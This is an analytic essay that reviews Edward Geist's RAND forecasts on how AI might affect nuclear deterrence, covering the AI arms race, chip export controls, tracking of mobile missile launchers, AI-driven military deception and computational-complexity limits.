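# Edward Geist's Forecasts on AI and Nuclear Deterrence, 2016–2023, and How They Have Fared

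## Background: Geist's three works and the basics of nuclear deterrence

Edward Moore Geist is a historian of nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organization that advises policymakers. He received his doctorate in Russian history from the University of North Carolina in 2013 and held nuclear security fellowships at Stanford University and in RAND's Washington office. Between 2016 and 2023 he published three works, one of them with a co-author, on how artificial intelligence (AI) might change the risk of nuclear war. He has since continued to write about both nuclear conflict and AI. RAND's list of his publications includes a model of nuclear crisis escalation from 2025 and four titles on AI from 2026.

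The earliest of the three works is a four-page essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers. Campaigners were then pressing for an agreement to ban autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, in the hope of preventing military competition over AI. Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, argued that the race was already well under way because AI research and defense work had been linked for so long. He added that the problem went well beyond autonomous weapons, since some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select targets at all. He urged AI researchers to monitor weapons developments and prepare for Track II diplomacy, unofficial talks between experts from rival countries.

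Two years later, Geist wrote a longer study with Andrew Lohn, a RAND engineer who worked on AI and cyber issues. Geist and Lohn's 26-page *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) looks ahead to 2040 and argues that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon. AI might lead a government to believe that an enemy can find its hidden missiles, or give leaders bad advice in a crisis. The study was part of RAND's Security 2040 program, which aimed to alert policymakers to the risks of emerging technologies, according to RAND's *Perils and Promise Over the Near Horizon* (2018). RAND funded the work with gifts from its supporters and its own operating income.

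In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Oxford University Press, 2023), Geist argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if hidden nuclear forces stay hidden. Much of that effect would come through deception. He expects states to use AI systems, which he calls fog-of-war machines, to make an enemy's picture of the battlefield less reliable. According to a review in Insight Turkey, he would rather map what strategists cannot know than build predictive models, and he offers no specific recommendations for arms control or crisis management. He titled his conclusion "A Case for (Tempered) Optimism".

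### What deterrence requires

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if some of the country's weapons would survive the attack. If an enemy could destroy the whole arsenal in one blow, both sides would know that the country could not retaliate. Nuclear powers therefore want a second-strike force, meaning weapons they expect to survive an enemy's first attack and hit back.

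Counterforce, the opposite aim, means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. As warheads grew more accurate, missiles in fixed underground silos became vulnerable to such attacks. Geist and Lohn explain that the United States, Russia and China responded by putting nuclear weapons on submarines and on mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire a ballistic missile and survive by moving and hiding. Russia and China rely heavily on mobile launchers, so a technology that could find them would threaten a part of the arsenal that was supposed to survive an attack.

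When two rivals both have forces that can survive a first strike, any all-out attack would destroy both societies. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. The superpowers found themselves in this condition, and both hoped to get out of it. Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a missile defense, while the Soviet Union built an elaborate civil defense program.

MAD deterred a Soviet surprise attack on the United States, but it also made it harder to believe that Washington would risk its own destruction to defend its European allies. American strategists tried to make that commitment more credible by threatening retaliation in proportion to the provocation. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, thought that five per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took ninety-five per cent. The arsenal that the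 United States built to reassure its allies alarmed Soviet leaders, who suspected preparations for a first strike.

### Three forms of stability that conflict

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have no significant incentive to act provocatively, whether by striking first, escalating a crisis or building more arms. Geist and Lohn divide it by timescale. First-strike stability exists when no state can attack out of the blue without serious fear of a devastating reply. Crisis stability, which concerns days or weeks, exists when leaders can get through a confrontation, such as those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, without sliding into war. Arms-race stability, which concerns years, exists when neither side's forces give it an advantage it could exploit.

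A policy that strengthens one of these can weaken another. Suppose that a country's missiles will launch automatically if an attack destroys its government. No enemy could gain from a surprise attack, so first-strike stability is high. But the same arrangement is very dangerous in a crisis, because both sides are moving forces to show resolve, warning systems can fail, and no person can check whether the alarm is real. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that did not exist. Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders reportedly considered an automatic launch system nicknamed Dead Hand. They seem to have rejected it for one called Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to field commanders but always require a human in the decision.

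Deterrence depends as much on what leaders believe as on the weapons they have. A state that can destroy its rival's missiles may not intend to, but the rival cannot be sure of that. The rival may decide to launch as soon as it detects an attack, or to strike first before it loses its weapons. Its leaders may also give way in a crisis, which makes counterforce attractive even to a government that would never use it.

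Deterrence is more complicated when there are more nuclear powers. During the Cold War, five of the six nuclear-armed states regarded the sixth, the Soviet Union, as their main enemy. There are now nine nuclear powers with overlapping rivalries, and a capability that one builds against a second can frighten a third. Geist and Lohn give the example of American interest in tracking a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers. Russia and China fear that the same technology could eventually threaten their own launchers.

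### How RAND made the 2018 study

The study grew out of three workshops in 2017, for which RAND brought together specialists in nuclear security and in AI under a rule that kept their names confidential. The first took place in Santa Monica on May 1 and had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. It started from the premise that the world politics of the coming decades are easier to foresee than the progress of AI. The group therefore worked from political scenarios:

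- Russia gains a significant lead in strategic nuclear weapons over the United States by the early 2030s, after the New START arms treaty collapses.
- China gradually reaches nuclear parity with the United States and Russia.
- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, and succeeds.
- A collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China.

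For each one, the participants filled in the details of the countries' nuclear forces and looked for places where AI might interest those countries. They also suggested that every destabilizing technology has a stabilizing counter.

Nineteen people met in San Francisco on May 25. Seven identified their field as AI, five as national security, three as both and four as neither. They discussed the tracking of hidden missiles, the use of decision support systems (software that advises human decision-makers but does not control weapons), and lessons from nuclear arms control for AI. They disagreed about tracking. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could find an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on training neural networks to produce realistic fakes, replied that states could exploit the weaknesses of machine learning to keep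 their forces hidden.

At the last workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, on June 9, the organizers asked people closer to policy what they would do about these problems. Eight of the 15 participants focused on nuclear issues, five focused on AI (mostly AI policy), and two knew military procurement. The US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department sent representatives.

Participants considered four paths for AI. In the first, machines become superintelligent and far surpass people. In the second, a "limited breakout", AI improves suddenly but stops short of superintelligence, for instance because a self-improving program reaches the limits of its hardware. In the third, continuous incremental progress brings AI to much the same level as a limited breakout. In the fourth, progress plateaus once current techniques mature. (The study's summary table labels this path "AI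 winter", the usual name for past periods of scarce funding, although the text distinguishes the two.) Geist and Lohn mostly set aside the first and last paths because they thought that a superintelligence would save or destroy humanity whatever the nuclear powers did, and that stalled progress would change little. They focused on the middle ground, where AI outdoes people at many tasks but still makes mistakes.

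They sorted expert opinion on that middle ground into named camps. One camp, the Complacents, thought the relevant tasks were too hard for AI. These experts expected that even by 2040, AI would lack the data to find hidden missiles and would fail to tell real launchers from decoys. They also thought that judging whether to escalate a nuclear crisis would require a machine that had already surpassed humans in general ability.

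Alarmists expected AI to upset the present balance, and some of them would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. They thought a tracking system could be destabilizing even if it didn't work, because an enemy that believed it worked would feel pressure to strike first or build a larger arsenal. Some participants had personal experience with earlier attempts to write algorithms for related purposes, and the results had left them uneasy.

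Subversionists based their view on how easily an adversary can make an AI system fail by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating its inputs. This vulnerability is stabilizing when a state is confident that it can fool the enemy's tracking system, because it can then trust its second-strike force again. But a state that thinks it can fool the enemy's warning system may be tempted to attack. Geist's 2023 book, with its fog-of-war machines, is closest to this camp.

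The workshops are weak evidence about the future. They had at most 50 participants, all invited, and Geist and Lohn report no votes or probabilities. They say only that participants "seemed" or "appeared" to reach several of the agreements they record. They also warn that participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most people in AI, so the Complacent view may have been underrepresented.

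### Whose claims they are

Workshop participants in the 2018 study agreed that AI has significant potential to upset the foundations of nuclear stability by 2040. This is the study's best-known claim, but RAND's press release of April 24, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), presents it as the paper's own finding. The participants disagreed about how or why this could happen, even within the same profession, but they agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI makes something new possible, before anyone understands its errors.

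Geist and Lohn also argue in their own names that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can actually do, and that a tracking system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. They think it is reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI will be able to advise on at least some aspects of escalation. Their most confident statement is that AI will "almost certainly" play a larger part in decisions leading up to war, on escalation and even on launch. Yet they close by saying that nobody can predict which of their scenarios, if any, will happen.

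Lohn and Geist (2018) gave their own view in a commentary published on April 30, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* They judged that machines less error-prone than humans at navigating a conflict were still far off, and that much work remained before anyone could or should rely on them to help avoid nuclear war. They thought it a real possibility that such machines would eventually emerge. Geist alone wrote the 2016 essay and the 2023 book, so the claims in those are his.

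### How to check a forecast that runs to 2040

Few of these statements predict that something will happen by a given date. Most are conditional, such as the claim that a government will feel pressure to build more weapons or to launch sooner if it comes to believe that AI can find its mobile launchers. The statements give no probabilities, and as of December 2026 the horizon of the 2018 study is still more than thirteen years away. A claim that something "could" happen is also compatible with almost any outcome.

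The absence of a nuclear war since 2018 is very weak evidence against them. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, if the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 0.5 percent and AI doubled it to 1 percent, the chance of eight years without a war would fall only from about 96 percent to 92 percent.

A better test before 2040 is whether the steps in each forecast have happened. In the forecast about hidden missiles, AI must first make the missiles easier to find, or a government must at least believe that it does. That government must then change its forces or plans partly because of AI. AI's role is the hardest part to establish, because Russian analysts were already worrying about American counterforce and missile defense before the study appeared. A new Russian missile is therefore weak evidence unless officials or planning documents connect it with AI. In the forecast about advice to leaders,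 armed forces must adopt advisory software, commanders must come to trust it more than they should, and an adversary must learn to subvert it. The 2016 essay is simpler to check, since its main claim was about a race already under way when Geist wrote.

Under this test, a forecast deserves less credit if it extended a trend that any informed observer could see at the time. A conditional forecast counts as open, not failed, if its condition has not yet been met. Governments keep most of their nuclear planning secret, so a step missing from the public record may still have happened.

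## The forecast of an AI arms race that could only be managed

In a 2016 essay, Geist judged a ban on autonomous weapons too narrow, and too late given AI's long ties to defense work. Geist wanted AI researchers to develop a "security culture" and help manage the race instead, in the hope that Track II talks might one day lead to arms control agreements.

### The case for a ban

Geist was answering a campaign whose best-known statement was the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* of July 2015. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, according to Sauer's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016). The letter's definition of autonomous weapons includes an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a preset description, but excludes cruise missiles and drones whose pilots choose the targets.

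The signers' main argument was that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need expensive materials that are hard to obtain. If one major power pushed ahead with them, they warned, the others would follow and mass-produce them, and the weapons would soon reach the black market, terrorists and warlords. One of the letter's drafters granted in Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) that a quadcopter with a gun would be crude, but worried about the arms race that might follow.

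Geist's point about history does not defeat this argument. The signers wanted to prohibit a kind of weapon, not military funding for research, and they noted that chemists and biologists had supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons. A ban can evidently follow an arms race, since chemical weapons had already been through one. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he recalls that Germany's interest in chemical weapons in the First World War came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. The comparison is weaker on verification. An inspector can test for a nerve agent, but a drone that flies under remote control one day may choose its own targets the next, after a software update.

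### The UN talks

Nobody has been able to test whether a ban would work, because governments have not agreed on one. They have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which now has 128 member states. When Geist's essay appeared, the members had held three informal meetings of experts.

Ten years later, on November 21, 2026, a week of talks in Geneva ended with a pledge to work out a possible accord by 2028. The members did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to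 the rules of procedure. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, had described diplomats' doubts about the outcome in September.

According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them. Some observers and former military officials now think states should be ready to start a separate process outside the consensus rule.

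Geist was right that the campaign would not stop military competition over AI. But he expected a ban to fail because it came too late, whereas some of the leading military powers refused to negotiate one. We cannot tell from this whether a ban in 2016 would have slowed them down. The signers' forecast that such weapons would be feasible within years has come only partly true. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some conflicts, but ABC News notes that they have not been widely deployed.

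### Whether it is an arms race

The history of AI supports what Geist says about its ties to defense work. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested in 1950 that work on computer chess would lead to machines for making strategic decisions in simplified military operations. The US Air Force supported the researchers who wrote the first working AI programs in the mid-1950s. In the late 1980s, an American project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for nuclear strikes on Soviet mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn point out that the software would not have controlled any weapons, since crews in B-2 bombers would have carried out the plans. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover this kind of dangerous use.

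Still, an arms race needs at least two competitors who respond to each other, and most of this history is about military funding for AI in one country, the United States. As late as 2018 Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering, said that there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it".

Scharre goes further and denies that there was a race even in 2021. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, caused by their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10 percent, sometimes 20 to 25 percent. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defense budget for 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of the total. Scharre also objects that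 AI is not a weapon, and compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which armies adopt for many purposes.

He still held this view in October 2025, when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for a podcast. According to the episode summary, AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget, and militaries are in an "adoption competition" in which the advantage goes to the one that learns to use the technology best.

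The spending figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If AI takes up 0.7 percent of a budget, doubling AI spending in a year raises the whole budget by only 0.7 percent. By Wallace's test, a cheap technology could hardly ever cause an arms race, however hard two countries competed over it. But the Pentagon's budget request for AI alone rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, or about 31 percent a year. The 2021 request is far smaller than Bloomberg's count for 2020, which suggests the two figures measure different things. Nobody has a reliable total, because AI is part of so many other programs.

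Scharre considers the competition risky and calls it a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Each side may automate more of its operations to keep up with the other's speed, until neither can control a war it has started. Either may also put AI into service before testing it properly. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. The effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

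### Military programs in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force. In the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Hegseth calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future and refers in passing to "the AI arms race". He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. A new board will meet monthly to waive any requirement not set by law, and officials will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. The strategy is the Pentagon's third for speeding up AI in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

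Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is very close to what Scharre feared. This is an instruction to accept some failures for the sake of speed, though it is unclear how far commanders will take it.

The strategy begins with seven projects, which support Geist's point that the problem is wider than autonomous weapons. One concerns new ways of fighting with AI, including against enemies who also have it. Others cover battle planning, simulation, intelligence, office work and access to commercial models for three million personnel. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not affect most of this work. Geist called some of these uses the riskiest, but whether they are depends on how much commanders come to rely on the software.

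Public evidence about China and Russia comes more from individual statements, demonstrations and reports than from budgets. China said in its 2019 defense white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. Peter Quaranto notes in an article for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute that at a 2025 exercise China showed four-legged robots that can fire weapons, and that the Russian and Ukrainian armies have reportedly used AI to guide swarms of drones over long distances. Scharre is more cautious. He told Rodriguez that people still controlled most of the drones in Ukraine remotely, and that the drones did not really work together.

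Other countries are joining the competition. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign policy institute, finds that investment in military AI is accelerating around the world and that commercial AI companies are increasingly part of national defense. Geist's description therefore fits 2026 better than it did 2016. He deserves some credit for seeing how broad the competition would be, but less for saying that it existed, since the signers of the open letter also expected an arms race unless governments acted.

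### Talks between experts

The Track II talks that Geist recommended took place. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, issued a joint statement in Beijing on red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The statement did not bind any government. Later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how much the unofficial talks contributed.

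Official efforts have been broad and weak. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents but setting no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

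Geist hoped that a security culture among AI researchers would help restrain the military use of their work. Hegseth has made this harder by telling the department to use models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, and to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Companies that accept those terms give up one of the few ways their staff could influence what the military does with a model.

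### Chip factories as a point of control

RAND's second workshop in 2017 considered how arms control for AI might work. Participants seemed to agree that governments could not copy the rules against nuclear proliferation, because the two technologies are too different. (Geist returned to the comparison in a 2025 RAND publication, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*.) They then looked for something that governments could control. Several AI researchers thought that the shortage of skilled people was temporary and that better simulations would make training data less important. A control regime for hardware might still be possible, because only a few factories made components such as graphics processing units, the chips used to train AI models.

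Most participants at the third workshop were skeptical of any form of arms control for AI. Many thought it was either impossible in practice or achievable only through unacceptable measures, such as interning AI researchers.

The hardware argument has held up well in one respect, since governments do seem able to slow AI development by restricting chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has repeatedly had to close gaps in the rules. One gap let Chinese companies use such chips in overseas data centers without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time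 between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this overseas access entirely.

The researchers had arms control in mind, though, with the United States also accepting limits and each side having some way to check on the other. Under the export rules, Washington restricts China's supply while the Pentagon plans to spend heavily on more computing power. China has no reason to support this arrangement, and the restrictions give it good reason to build its own chips. Chatham House sees a wider pattern, in which countries worried about technological dependence develop their own AI and their own "chokepoints". The skeptics at the workshop have not been proved wrong, since no one has tried to negotiate the kind of regime they doubted.

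### New nuclear weapons and the fear of AI

In their 2018 study, Geist and Lohn describe a second kind of arms race, in nuclear weapons themselves. A government that fears for its second-strike force, rightly or wrongly, may build unfamiliar weapons to protect it. They cite missile defense as a precedent, because pursuing it had upset arms-race stability even where the technology did not work. The idea is still current. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers in 2026, names arms racing as one of three ways AI raises the risk of nuclear war.

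Their leading example was Status-6, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone now known as Poseidon. In November 2015 Russian television showed a briefing slide about it, apparently by accident, although most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. The slide gave the drone a range of up to 10,000 kilometers. The drone would carry a huge thermonuclear warhead to the American coast after a first strike on Russia. Communication under water is difficult, so it would have to find its own way past American defenses. Russian press accounts said it would use AI to do so.

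AI therefore helps make Poseidon possible, but that doesn't make it the reason Russia wanted the drone. Geist and Lohn themselves trace Poseidon to Russian worries about both American counterforce and missile defense. When Vladimir Putin presented it and the Sarmat missile in March 2018, he blamed the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that had limited missile defenses. A weapon that travels underwater avoids missile interceptors, so missile defense is enough to explain the drone. Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it.

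Sarmat is a better case for the study's argument. It is a large, silo-based missile with several warheads, a type Russia once planned to replace with mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn think Russian leaders changed course because they had begun to doubt that the mobile launchers would survive. An enemy can easily find a silo, so Russia would have to launch the missile before enemy warheads arrived or rely on Mozyr', a defense system that would make them explode a short distance away. This puts Russian leaders under pressure to launch early in a crisis.

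Russia's motive for building Sarmat is an inference, however, and AI is only part of it. The Russian military debate that Geist and Lohn cite included the danger of a disarming non-nuclear strike. Better sensors and more accurate missiles would add to that danger even without AI. A heavy missile with many warheads is also useful against missile defenses. Sarmat is therefore much stronger evidence that fear of counterforce can change an arsenal than that fear of AI changed Russia's.

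China's build-up is larger and harder to explain. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024, and in 2021 independent researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite images. Geist and Lohn had written that China, like Russia, appeared to believe that the United States was trying to use AI against its nuclear forces. Hundreds of silos would make a disarming strike harder, because an attacker would have to aim at all of them. But China might also have built them if it were worried only about missile defense, or if it wanted the arsenal of a great power. No public Chinese document settles the question.

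The workshop scenario in which China reaches parity with the United States and Russia was a premise for discussion, so the study deserves little credit for the fact that it has partly come true. The same applies to the scenario that began with the collapse of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its confrontation with the West over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. AI played no visible part in either event. The treaty's end is still relevant to what Geist and Lohn feared, because a Russian or American government that loses confidence in its second-strike force can now deploy more warheads without breaking a legal limit.

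## Whether AI can find hidden nuclear forces

Whether Russia is right to doubt its mobile launchers depends partly on whether an enemy could find and hit them before they moved. Geist and Lohn studied this question with a model that Brien Alkire and Jim Powers had built in unpublished work at RAND. The model accounts for the limits of sensors and image processing, the speed of each weapon, and the size of the area it destroys.

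### The 2018 tracking model

Suppose an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is at the moment of firing. The launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight, so the attacker has to cover every place it could have reached. At 30 kilometers an hour in open country, that is a circle with a radius of 1 kilometer after two minutes, 5 after ten and 10 after twenty. The area grows with the square of the delay, from about 3 square kilometers to 79 and then 314. (The speed is only an illustration, and a launcher that has to stay on roads has fewer places to go.)

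In the model, if the flight takes ten minutes, an attacker needs three 475-kiloton W88 warheads, carried on the American Trident II submarine missile, for each launcher. With the 100-kiloton W76, the attacker needs five. An attack on 100 launchers would therefore use 300 W88s, even if the attacker knew every launcher's position when it fired. Nuclear cruise missiles launched from nearby would need only one or two warheads per launcher. At flight times of a few minutes, even conventional munitions might be enough.

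The relevant delay starts when the weapon last receives the target's position, so a missile that accepts an update in flight needs fewer warheads. AI could shorten this delay by finding launchers in images more quickly, but it can't make a ballistic missile arrive sooner. Geist and Lohn concluded that even an attacker with fairly sophisticated AI would need to base its weapons very close to the launchers. They suggested that rivals agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away. Inspectors could check this much more easily than software.

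An attacker with weapons that close would still have only minutes to strike, and might feel it had to seize the chance. The defender, seeing those weapons gather around its borders, might fire first to avoid losing its missiles. This is partly why Geist and Lohn thought a nearly effective system could be more dangerous than one that works.

If a hypothetical system has a 95 percent chance of finding each of 50 launchers, independently of the others, its chance of finding all 50 is about 8 percent. On average, two or three launchers survive. A government that mistook this nearly effective system for a fully effective one could start a nuclear war believing that nobody could retaliate. The RAND model supports only the technical half of this argument, because it counts warheads and how leaders would behave is a guess.

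### Why more data may not be enough

In his 2023 book, Geist is more skeptical that anyone will ever have a complete view of an enemy's forces. American officers had promised one for decades. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, said that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and no military can do this. According to Insight Turkey, Geist traces the hope of a complete view to SAGE, an American air defense computer network of the 1950s.

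Geist thinks these disappointments follow from theoretical computer science and would continue with better machines. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford, sets out the book's two main reasons in his review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). One is that data may be false in ways nobody has foreseen. A report of troop movements may come from an enemy agent, or a faulty sensor may distort the record of a missile test. To make sense of such data, an analyst needs a theory of what to ignore. The data cannot supply that theory, because any data that seemed to support it might also be false.

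The other reason is computational complexity, the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. Extra data rules some of them out, but the computer must check each new reading against all the others. Geist argues that even a little more data can therefore increase the computation needed faster than anyone can supply it. He compares the problem to a bureaucracy in which a clerk may demand another form before signing the first, so an application may take centuries even if the clerks work hard. A plan to destroy an enemy's launchers is useless unless the computer finishes it while the launchers are still roughly where the sensors saw them.

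An analyst can throw away data that takes too many resources to process, but has to know which data is safe to throw away, and this brings back the problem of unreliable information.

### Fog-of-war machines

Geist also expects the hider to make the finder's job harder on purpose. Four years before the book, he and his RAND colleague Marjory Blumenthal had already used the term "fog of war machines" for automated planners of deception, in *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019). They started from the generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves by learning from the other. The technique is best known for producing photographs of people who don't exist. Geist and Blumenthal thought militaries could adapt it to imitate the radar or radio signature of an important target.

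A fake can be useful even if it does not pass for a real launcher. Geist and Blumenthal also imagine arrangements of decoys, false signals and real equipment that make no sense to a computer or a human analyst. Software for detecting fakes would probably help little, because it has to learn from genuine examples, which the side hiding its forces can keep scarce. That side can also mix artificial traces into its genuine radio traffic so that the traffic looks fake.

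The hider's main advantage is that it has complete data on its own forces and can test its tricks in simulations, while the finder has to work from noisy and possibly deceptive data. Lin thinks it absurd to expect a nuclear power to do nothing while its second-strike force becomes visible. Bomber crews countered radar with jamming, strips of reflective chaff and low flight, and missile designers countered missile defenses with multiple warheads and other aids to penetration.

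A made-up example with decoys shows how this works. Suppose there are 10 launchers and 90 decoys, and a sensor flags 90 percent of the launchers and 20 percent of the decoys. It flags 9 launchers and 18 decoys, so one flag in three is a launcher. If the hider builds better decoys, which the sensor flags 60 percent of the time, it flags 54 decoys, and only one flag in seven is a launcher. The sensor still flags 9 launchers, but at three W88s per flag, the attacker now needs 189 warheads instead of 81 and still misses one launcher.

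A second sensor helps the attacker if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has the same error rates, its errors are independent, and the attacker fires only where both sensors detect a launcher. About 70 percent of the targets are then real with the poorer decoys, and 20 percent with the better ones. The attacker also misses about two launchers, because each sensor fails to detect some. A decoy that matches a launcher's appearance, heat and radar reflection will fool several sensors at once, so their errors would not be independent.

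Some of RAND's own research favors the side searching for hidden forces. A RAND report on adversarial attacks, which alter an object or its image so that AI fails to recognize it, finds that they threaten American military systems less than academic work implies. The attacks are hard to design and use outside the laboratory, and combining different kinds of sensors makes them less effective still. These findings weaken the case for the more exotic parts of a fog-of-war machine, but they do less damage to the general idea because, according to the same report, cheaper and more practical methods of hiding often work better.

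Geist has developed the idea since the book. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report he wrote with six others, includes hiding against finding as one of the four competitions. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report describes software that would direct swarms of decoys, move troops while satellites are out of view, and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion. The MIT Security Studies Program's summary (2026) quotes the report as advising the US military to look for ways to use AI in deception.

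Geist's emphasis changed after 2018. In that year's study with Lohn, fooling an enemy's AI was an idea held by one of three camps, and the main worked example described an attacker who nearly succeeds. By October 2019 he was arguing that AI could help hiders at least as much as finders, and the book goes further and predicts a "deception-dominant" world. The danger he describes also changed, from mainly a government's fear that it has lost its deterrent to governments' inability to tell how strong anyone is.

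Geist and Blumenthal expected that world to be "more jittery", because even if two governments sincerely wanted to build trust, neither could rule out that the other was deceiving it. The 2018 point about beliefs still applies, since good decoys may protect a country's missiles without convincing its leaders that the missiles are safe.

### How much complexity theory can prove

Lin admires the book but adds two qualifications. The mathematical results apply to the worst possible battlefield, and the ones commanders face may be much easier. A commander also may not need the best answer. Approximation algorithms find an answer within a guaranteed factor of the best one, often with far less computation, although the guarantee fails if the designers have made wrong assumptions about the problem.

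Both points are right, but they matter less for nuclear forces than for ordinary battles. A hider will try to create the hard cases, as far as its resources allow. Finding 90 percent of the enemy's tanks may well be enough to win a battle, but a country that finds the same share of the enemy's nuclear missiles could still lose its cities to the rest.

ScienceBlog reports that the 2026 RAND study calls information fusion, the combining of data from many sensors into one picture, NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that results of this type concern fully general methods and don't limit what AI can do in practice. This slightly overstates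 the point, but programs do solve many large NP-hard scheduling problems well enough to be useful.

In October 2026 AI overturned a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis was that the worst-case time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. OpenAI released a refutation with a machine-checked proof on October 26, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude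 model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

P versus NP remains open, so the refutation does not undermine the argument from NP-hardness. Lin's account of the book does not rely on the hypothesis either, but it does rely on demand for computing growing faster than supply, and the refutation makes some difference to that claim. If each added variable doubled the work, a computer twice as fast could handle only one more variable. With a subexponential method, doubling the computer's speed tends to add more variables as problems get larger.

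Subexponential methods can still be too slow to be useful. A hypothetical method might need 2^(n/log n) steps for n variables, with the logarithm in base 2. For 1,000 variables, it would take about 50,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. A method that needed 2^√n steps would finish almost at once on the same machine. Both methods are subexponential, so a military planner can learn very little about a method's speed from that term alone.

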